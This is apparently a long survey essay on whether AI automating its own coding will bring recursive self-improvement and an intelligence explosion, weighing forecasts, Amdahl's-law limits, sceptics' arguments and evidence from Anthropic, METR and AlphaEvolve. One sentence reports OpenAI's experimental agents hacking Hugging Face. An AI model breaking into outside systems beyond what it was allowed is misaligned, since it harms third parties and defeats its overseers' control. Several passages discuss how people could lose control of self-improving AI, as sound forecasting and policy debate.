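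A reader who shares the view gave a shorter version in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects. The reader thought superhuman coders were plausible within a few years, and that unassisted humans would then need perhaps five more years to automate all of AI research. If the coders made that work five times faster, it would take one year. The reader called *AI 2027* quite aggressive but plausible.

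#### Why superhuman coding gives only a fivefold speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but to speed up research far less. Researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results, and faster coding helps little with any of this. They expect most of the gain to come from better use of chips. Today a company spreads its chips over several projects, partly because each team spends much of its time writing code. If code took no time, the company could give all its chips to the most important project and start each experiment as soon as the last one finished. They estimate that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. Smaller experiments and fewer wasted ones would each multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments would help a little more. They lower the estimate somewhat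 because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The product is about 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call "just a guess".

*AI 2027* already accepts that coding is only part of research, which is a common objection to it. Its argument depends on the next step, in which AI also learns to choose experiments and interpret results. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this skill research taste, which is much the same as research judgement.

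Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will prove hard for AI. They give a 55% chance that it will lack some skills because its training never taught them. Engineers would then build new training exercises, such as predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, or having a model whose training data ends six months ago pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. That could take people about two years, or about five if the exercises needed much more computing power. They give the remaining 30% to a deeper problem that would need new science. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a piece of research matters. They guess that people would need about five years to solve this, partly because AI has overcome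 similar obstacles in the past decade.

The forecast's numbers are harder to defend than its sequence of milestones, and the later multipliers have less evidence behind them than the earlier ones. For the superhuman researcher, adding up the separate gains produced a multiplier of 417, which the forecasters rejected because it felt too high. They preferred two survey-based estimates, which gave 26 and 24. One of these drew on a poll of six AI safety researchers about working with fewer chips. It also used the answers of eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, who were asked how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researchers. The forecasters' 80% range for the final step is 2.4 to a million years of human work. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they admit that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

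### Acceleration without good judgement

If AI never learned to choose its own research directions, the *AI 2027* sequence would stall after the superhuman coder. In "When AI builds itself", Anthropic argues that AI progress could accelerate anyway. Brilliant new ideas in the field arrive years apart. Anthropic's examples are the Transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Between such ideas, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this sort of work. Anthropic quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and says that AI is increasingly automating the perspiration.

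On this account, people would mostly set directions, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Each researcher would then direct far more work than before. Anthropic concludes that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good judgement.

The argument makes a good case that automated coding would accelerate AI development, but a weaker one that the gains would compound. By Amdahl's law, if setting directions takes 5% of a project's time and people do it no faster than before, the project can finish at most 20 times faster. For the gains to keep compounding, better models would also have to reduce the time people spend setting directions, for example by helping them reject bad ideas sooner. The calculation also ignores the time experiments take to run, which is one reason Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier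 for perfect coding is only 5.

Anthropic also argues that judgement may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. But it concedes that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce judgement.

### Later, then sooner

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later than the scenario's dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

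At the end of 2025 the group, now called the AI Futures Project, pushed its forecast for full coding automation back by three to five years. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the change came mostly from better modelling, since the earlier forecast had assumed too much help from AI before coding was fully automated. The new model kept the sequence of automated coding, then automated judgement, then an intelligence explosion, but its simulations vary widely. Superintelligence arrives within months of the superhuman researcher in some simulations, while in others the explosion stalls until the company gets more chips. Eli Lifland put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year at only 30%.

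During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

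By August the group had a method that depended less on test scores. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put this factor at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and estimated that the gain doubles every five months. An automated coder would correspond to a factor of about 20. Reaching that would take a little over four doublings of the gain, or about 21 months. The starting figure is uncertain because the evidence for it ranged from a METR study that found almost no gain to an Anthropic staff survey that reported a factor of 4.

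The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was a new METR report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

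They reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been so wrong. Their dates moved back by years and then forward again within twelve months, so they can't be very precise about timing. But the revisions show that they change their minds in both directions when the evidence changes. Throughout, they have kept the claim that coding comes first and judgement has to follow.

### Mowshowitz on the autumn evidence

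METR had used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company's AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read this as a sign that time was running out. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, and that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

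Mowshowitz was more surprised by other people's surprise than by the report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same in public for months, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Part of the disagreement comes from what outsiders can see, since someone who looks only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz finds that this explanation fails once the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

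Mowshowitz acknowledges a weakness in this reading, which is that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for what happens next. The report also covers only one company. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could still appear, the results could matter less than expected, or the laboratories could choose to stop. But he expects that if recursive self-improvement comes this quickly, it will probably go very badly.

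### What would have to be true

The view predicts that AI will keep taking over research work other than coding, including the choice of experiments. The share of work done under only high-level supervision, which Anthropic puts at 26%, should therefore keep rising, and a superhuman researcher should follow within a few years of the automated coder. The central prediction would be wrong if AI wrote practically all the code for years while people still chose nearly all the experiments.

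The extra work must also produce better AI. A laboratory can run ten times as many experiments and learn little from most of them. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what share of research contributions is made by AI. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Without these figures, outsiders can't easily tell whether faster progress comes from AI's help or from buying more chips.

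An intelligence explosion requires AI progress to keep accelerating. According to the AI Futures Project, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the one before. In the fastest cases, better research judgement alone shortens the doubling time, without more chips. The clearest test would be whether a company's AI progress kept accelerating after its supply of chips stopped growing. Continued acceleration would be strong evidence for the view, and a slowdown in step with the chips would count heavily against it.

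For automated coding to lead to superintelligence, skill at AI research must carry over to other fields. Otherwise the result would only be an extraordinary AI researcher. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. If skill does carry over, the models that laboratories build with automated research should also improve quickly at work that no program can grade, such as legal advice or running a business.

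A late arrival would not refute the view if companies had deliberately slowed down. The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues published them with a call for an industry-wide pause.

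## The view that automated coding is only the automation of software work

Many critics accept that AI now writes most of the code inside the leading companies but deny that this brings superintelligence closer. They think programmers have gained a powerful tool and the rest is conjecture. Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hyster-AI* on 2 December that fears of AI escaping human control have no basis in reality, but conceded that recursive self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it". Critics who explain their reasons at length give quite different ones, and some of these have held up better than others.

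### Newport and the missing explanation

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objected in late 2025 that people who fear superintelligence never explain how anyone would build it. He had listened to an interview in which Yudkowsky went straight to the dangers. Newport compared Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would first want to know why the speaker expects anyone to clone one.

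Newport says that nearly all of these people, when pressed, answer that an AI slightly smarter than humans will build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because it leaves the hard engineering to a machine that doesn't exist yet.

An AI safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people would be right to discuss how to contain it, even if the sceptics among those experts expected the work to take 15 years instead of five. The researcher added that human brains can do things far beyond language models, and must use some method that someone may discover and run on chips. This argument is a good reason to think about superintelligence in advance, but it doesn't connect it with today's coding tools.

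Kokotajlo and Lifland had published their milestones, with an estimate for each step, before Newport wrote, and Chan and colleagues have since described how a growing AI workforce could speed up its own improvement. It is therefore wrong to say that nobody has offered an explanation of that connection. Newport's complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of the evidence, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast relies heavily on intuition.

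Newport also wrote in 2025 that the best coding models struggled with anything more advanced than simple demonstrations. That is no longer true, as the conversion of Bun shows. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, which Newport wrote in 2026, describes coding agents as a common technology that millions of developers use daily with few problems. Newport's conclusion stayed the same, although one of the reasons for it no longer held. In the newer essay, Newport argues that superintelligence is still many key innovations away, and that the laboratories avoid this problem by assuming that their models will solve it.

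One reader answered that the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the first perfect score only in November. That score was achieved with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. This rapid rise makes it hard to be confident that the missing innovations are far off, but we can't tell from it how many there are.

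In the same essay, Newport still calls for intervention against the laboratories, arguing that chasing superintelligence leads them to run reckless experiments. Newport gives the example of OpenAI's experimental agents, which hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

### Salvaggio on work that a program can check

Salvaggio accepts that AI has become much better at coding and explains why this might not spread. Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Engineers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or code that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training adjusts the weights so that text like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely. Salvaggio says this is why many users noticed a jump in ability in early 2025.

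If this explanation is right, the training should produce rapid progress in code and mathematics, and that progress is weak evidence of progress at work that a program can't check. Salvaggio was writing shortly after METR's report on Anthropic, which had led some observers to bring their forecasts forward. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Salvaggio objects that the tests behind METR's estimate also tend to have checkable answers, but notes that METR does not describe the tests it used. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the objection applies.

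Salvaggio's other argument is about systems that learn mainly from themselves. The agents in a swarm are usually copies of one model. Without new information from outside, Salvaggio expects their choices to converge, much as a microphone too close to its loudspeaker produces a howl. This is why it matters what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Every automated loop replaces some human judgement with a signal, such as a test score, and the loop can only be as good as that signal. Even if the "self" is the whole laboratory, people there still supply many of the signals. Salvaggio also cites an experiment in which agents did badly at open-ended research.

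But much of AI research is checkable too, which is one reason Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate it early. Salvaggio's distinction therefore divides AI research itself instead of separating it from coding. The comparison with a microphone is also imperfect, because an experiment can contradict the model's prediction and so bring in outside information. The copies may still all choose the same unhelpful experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their own estimate to account for this.

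The boundary may also move, because Kokotajlo and Lifland propose training exercises that would turn part of research judgement into a task a program can mark. If that works, there would be reason to expect the method behind the gains in coding to improve judgement too.

### Marcus on faster coding

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, a response to "When AI builds itself", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI) from recursive self-improvement. He defines AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do, autonomously, and takes recursive self-improvement to mean that AI is a useful coding tool for people. He considers recursive self-improvement achieved and AGI much harder, because AGI will need new ideas as well as better-optimised code. Marcus accuses Anthropic of a bait and switch for raising the prospect of humans losing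 control when, in his view, all it had really shown was faster coding "entirely under human control".

This disagreement is partly about words, since Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in its much stricter sense. Anthropic and Marcus agree that AI has made coding faster and that people are still in charge, but they disagree about what comes next. Marcus's accusation is fair insofar as faster coding alone doesn't establish the "compounding acceleration" that Anthropic inferred from its evidence.

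Marcus agrees that the progress is real but, in a postscript, attributes it to harnesses and symbolic tools (conventional software that follows explicit rules) rather than to larger neural networks. The postscript repeats Marcus's long-held view that neural networks need such tools to make up for their weaknesses. This explanation is in tension with the claim that a faster coding tool is nothing to worry about. If better software around a model makes the system more capable, then an AI that is good at writing software can improve AI systems without changing the model's weights. ELITE, for example, became much better at repairing software while its model stayed the same. Marcus could still be right that no amount of this leads to general intelligence, but coding would then matter more to AI progress than the phrase "coding tool" suggests.

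### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) set out the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect it to transform society, but over decades. They reject a sudden takeoff and describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

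Their argument depends on separating stages that move at different speeds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference lecture from July, Narayanan (2026) distinguished four. Researchers improve the models, which is happening quickly. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Early users learn to work with the products. Finally, organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, which is the slowest stage and has hardly begun even in software. Electricity followed the same pattern. Factory owners at first only replaced their steam engines with electric power, and were disappointed. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity let them rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

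Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, use software engineering as a test case because AI is most advanced there and few regulations limit its use. They divide the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that a team understands and can answer for. AI has shortened the second part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. They don't expect AI to eliminate the other two parts. Once a company can leave a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and people move on to harder decisions that still give their company an advantage.

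In the lecture, Narayanan applied the same thinking to recursive self-improvement, treating self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate developments, none of which implies any other. A company that announced an AI had built its own successor might mean that a program had tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, as automated tuning software has done for years, or that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expects something closer to the first in the near future, with large gains in speed and efficiency, which a program can measure, and much less progress in creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

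Even a very capable AI would face limits outside the laboratory. A new medicine may need trials lasting 10 to 15 years with thousands of patients, and chaos in the atmosphere makes a precise weather forecast a year ahead practically impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they rarely discuss self-improvement because an AI that redesigns itself would not remove these obstacles.

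Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution did not select humans for tasks like forecasting elections, so there is little reason to think people are close to the best possible performance at them. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends less on biology than on learning and tools, which now include AI. They made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, although giving to charity is not clearly against a donor's interests.

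A more serious difficulty is that most of these obstacles lie outside AI companies. Software teams need people to decide what to build partly because the software has to satisfy customers, managers and regulators. An internal AI experiment may only need to improve a single number, and no customer has to approve the result before the next experiment starts. The framework gives good reasons to expect AI to change the economy slowly, but weaker reasons to expect slow progress inside AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

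Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Narayanan commented on an Anthropic chart showing how much work the company delegates to AI. Narayanan wrote that delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, improving recursively and setting off an intelligence explosion are all different things, and that the chart's line for the highest level of autonomy was still at 0%. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because some of their work between tasks is too hard to specify, and welcomes this as a way of staying in control. But Narayanan also warns that a fully closed loop could break that control, and considers such a loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power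 a company uses.

### Compilers, chip-design software and earlier models

Computers have helped to build their successors for decades. A compiler translates the code people write into the instructions a processor carries out, and engineers often use an existing compiler to translate the source code of the next version. If this translation counts as writing code, programs were writing nearly all the code that computers run long before language models existed. Chip designers likewise use software running on existing chips to lay out new ones. Both feedback loops have made engineers far more productive without causing runaway improvement.

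Narayanan sees coding agents as the next wave of programming tools. Each wave since machine code has made programmers nearly ten times as productive, while employment in software has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL each raised hopes that people without special training would soon write their own software. They also recall "No Silver Bullet", an essay from 40 years ago by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. Brooks distinguished the difficulty caused by clumsy tools, which better tools can remove, from the difficulty of specifying exactly what a program should do, which remains however good the tools are.

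Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024) counted more than 30 ways in which Meta had used its Llama models to filter or produce training data for Llama 3.1. Despite this automation, the number of people credited rose from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. The article predicted that agents might write 80, 90 or 95% of the code for new models within a few years, and that no single moment would mark a takeover.

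The usual reply is that older tools never took over a growing share of the whole task. A compiler translates code, and it will not start deciding which program to write however much engineers improve it. In about three years, language models have gone from suggesting snippets to writing whole files and running experiments. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, told Axios that people have always had to come up with the ideas for improving a technology, and asked what happens when the technology can do this itself. Thompson (2026) makes the same contrast in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, noting that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets".

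Under Amdahl's law, automating 90% of a project can make it at most ten times as fast, while automating 99% raises the limit to a hundred times. The last few per cent can therefore matter more than everything before them. This suggests that productivity could rise suddenly when AI takes over the last of the programming. Understanding AI argued that it would not, because AI would already be doing most of the work. A reader disagreed in a comment under the article, writing that self-improvement becomes dominant only once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks.

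However, the calculation assumes that the amount of work left for people stays the same. Meta's growing team and the long rise in software employment suggest that new work for people appears as machines take over the old. This is a reason to expect people to stay busy, but earlier tools did not learn to do the new work themselves. The argument from history would fail if AI learned to do that work as quickly as it appeared.

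### The older predictions in late 2026

Some sceptical claims from a year ago have failed. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that the record showed no sign of an intelligence explosion. The paper stated that self-improvement experiments always levelled off after one or two cycles, that people produced every major new design, and that progress was not accelerating.

The first claim was already too strong, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had improved its scaffold over 80 rounds earlier that year. The second is weaker now that Recursive's automated system has helped find Flint's basic design. METR's estimate for Anthropic contradicts the third, at least for one company. El Louadi also cited shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, as evidence of diminishing returns, but this was poor evidence even at the time because scores on any test must rise more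 slowly as they approach 100%.

In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to great feats of scientific creativity, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a famous collection of mathematical puzzles. That remark was soon out of date too. By November, AI had helped to prove some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, which is far more than a few exceptions. A program can check a mathematical proof, so these results fit the distinction that Narayanan and Salvaggio draw between work a program can check and work it can't.

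Other predictions have held up. Understanding AI was right about the share of code and has so far been right that there would be no clear moment of takeover. According to Narayanan, many teams now have AI write practically all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. El Louadi's central claim also still holds, because nobody has yet observed sustained, open-ended self-improvement without people directing it. But this doesn't settle the dispute, since the forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion didn't expect one by now either.

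Arguments based on something AI could not yet do, such as write a large program, have held up worst. Improvements in coding alone can't refute the arguments that have lasted, which are based on the difference between writing code and the other work that research requires.

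## The view that AI research speeds up but meets limits

Some researchers think AI will speed up its own development a good deal but won't cause an intelligence explosion, because progress will be held back by whatever AI can't speed up. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts in *Lossy self-improvement* that models have become central to building the next models. An intelligence explosion also requires that AI can keep improving itself, that each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and that the process keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

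Part of the friction comes from supervising agents. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a lot. Some people can keep 30 or 40 agents busy, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects models that manage other agents to run into the same problem soon, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

The research itself is another source of friction. An agent can work on improving a single score, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model already does well. Lambert recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs and settings, caused excitement but never changed a researcher's job. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers any time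 soon. People will also keep deciding who gets a company's chips, though Lambert thinks this will slow progress only slightly.

### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind this view comes from computer design. In 1967 the American computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it gets faster, then

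speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The bottom of the fraction is the new total time, if the old total was 1. The unchanged work still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated work now takes p/s.

Suppose that coding is half of a research project and AI makes it 8 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56 of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be 2. Once coding is 8 times faster, all further progress in coding can therefore make the project only another eighth faster. The result depends heavily on p:

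| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share gets 8 times faster | Limit if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 20 |

*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, takes its value of p, the share of work that AI can speed up, from a 2019 Microsoft study of 5,928 software developers. The developers spent about 44% of their time on tasks that AI can now help with, such as coding, testing and documentation. Making all of those tasks 10 times faster would make the developers 1.66 times as productive overall. AI researchers divide their time differently, and may spend much of it waiting for experiments, so this figure is only a rough guide to the gain in an AI laboratory.

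The formula also assumes that each task waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to AI-written chip designs, warns that real projects are less orderly. People can check one piece of code while AI writes the next, but faster coding saves no time if the code was already finished before a reviewer was free to look at it. Agents may also help with planning and checking, which would make p larger than coding's share of the work.

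The amount of work can also grow. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with a more powerful computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Coding agents seem to have a similar effect. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs that nobody would otherwise have made. The engineer who oversaw Claude's roughly 800 API fixes estimated that they would have taken a person four years. A company can therefore produce far more code without finishing its next model much sooner.

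### When review fell behind

Human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic and could become a bigger one. The company expects people to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend that time reviewing instead. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, how fast they review will limit AI development.

Other software teams report the same problem. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a small interview study, one engineer estimated that checking a piece of AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. On those figures, generating the code instantly would make the whole process of generating and checking only a quarter to a third faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes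 but completed only 21% more tasks, and reviews took 91% longer. The changes were much larger on average, which probably explains some of the delay.

AI can relieve this bottleneck too. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Claude's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the result suggests that review need not remain a human job. But the test didn't measure how many bugs people would catch that the reviewer would miss.

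Anthropic has met another bottleneck outside engineering. Its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic suggests that finding and removing bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

### AlphaEvolve and its one per cent

AI's effect on its own production is easier to measure for a single tool. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025) introduced a coding agent that had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. The agent starts with a program and an automatic test that scores each version of it. A fast Gemini model suggests many changes to the program, and a stronger one suggests fewer but better changes. The highest-scoring versions help shape the next round of prompts.

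AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google had already been using the rule for over a year, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

Amdahl's law explains why speeding up the calculation by 23% shortened training by only 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by about 5%. Google would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time. Gemini models did help to make later Gemini models faster to train, but in 2025 this feedback was far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

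A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it to design the company's next AI chips, which include one of the circuits it proposed. In two days it found better rules for managing a cache, a store of data that a computer can access quickly. Similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a much bigger gain than Google's, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years optimising Gemini's code.

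Google did not give a new figure for Gemini's training time, so outsiders can't tell whether the 1% reduction has grown. But AlphaEvolve is only one tool. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast in late 2026 as before. That estimate covers everything Anthropic's staff do with AI, and it suggests a much larger total effect.

### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026, Anthropic described three possible futures. It thinks the first, in which the trend stalls, is unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far. If today's methods failed to produce good research judgement, progress would need a new idea on the scale of the Transformer. Even then, today's models would still have large effects. Within weeks, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from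 finding flaws to repairing them.

In the second future, which Anthropic thinks it is heading into, gains compound while people still direct the research. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, a gain of 100 to 1,000 times per person. By Amdahl's law, the work left for people would have to shrink to between 1% and 0.1% of what it was. Leaving even 5% of it to people would limit the gain to 20 times. The most ambitious version of this future therefore requires AI to take over most of the work of directing research as well, which brings it close to the third future.

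In the third future, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on computing power and on how quickly they find more efficient methods. People mostly oversee and check the work. Like Narayanan, Anthropic expects that slow processes outside the laboratory, such as learning a drug's long-term effects, would still limit progress.

Lambert's forecast, in which AI improves quickly for years but the gains do not compound, lies between the first two futures. The third future does not guarantee an explosion either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some people think fully automating AI research is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. In the paper's models, however, acceleration depends on how much a gain in one AI generation's abilities improves the next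 generation.

### What researchers told interviewers

People who build AI disagree about how much these limits matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, after inviting 182. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

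The researchers interviewed largely agreed on the early stages. Seventeen described AI getting better at programming and then gradually taking over research, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, so many of the researchers worried about automated research without being convinced that it would cause an explosion. Computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce many ideas and that the difficulty was telling good ones from bad ones.

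People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. University researchers were more divided, and several saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work and a company researcher who expected the change to be gradual.

The interviewees explained this divide in several ways. Company researchers discussed self-improvement regularly, with encouragement from their leaders, and had seen earlier predictions of AI's limits fail. A doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being a bit of a crackpot" in colleagues' eyes. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies,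 so self-selection may explain some of the divide.

Field and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and they interviewed too few people for the percentages to mean much. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place before the rapid progress of 2026. One professor named 10,000 lines of correct code as a key milestone, and the conversion of Bun has since run to about 500,000 lines. Experts at a workshop on automated AI research, run by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, also reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

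### Whether limits only delay the explosion

People who expect an intelligence explosion accept most of this arithmetic. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, a superhuman coder speeds up research only fivefold. But they argue that each limit lasts only until AI learns to do the work that causes it, as is already happening with code review.

Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, as saying that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering on its own. Agents now do such work routinely. Erdil also argued that AI would run short of data, because the real world contains too much detail to work out by reasoning alone. Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought replied that AI companies can produce much of the data they need for AI research themselves, such as records of how their staff do it.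 Davidson thought limited computing power was a more serious obstacle, but that AI might find ways to need less of it.

METR (2026) published a note in July by two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, and the possibility that AI gets better at AI research without getting much better at other things. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, goes further and says that Anthropic understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

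The objection is strongest against people who treat today's bottlenecks as permanent. But it doesn't show that AI will remove the next bottleneck as quickly as the last, and a ten-year delay would give governments far more time than a one-year delay. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic fits the early part of an explosion, but it also fits a single step up to a faster, steady pace, which is roughly what Lambert expects. If the pace kept rising through 2027, that would count against Lambert's forecast.

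### Whether the view trusts companies too much

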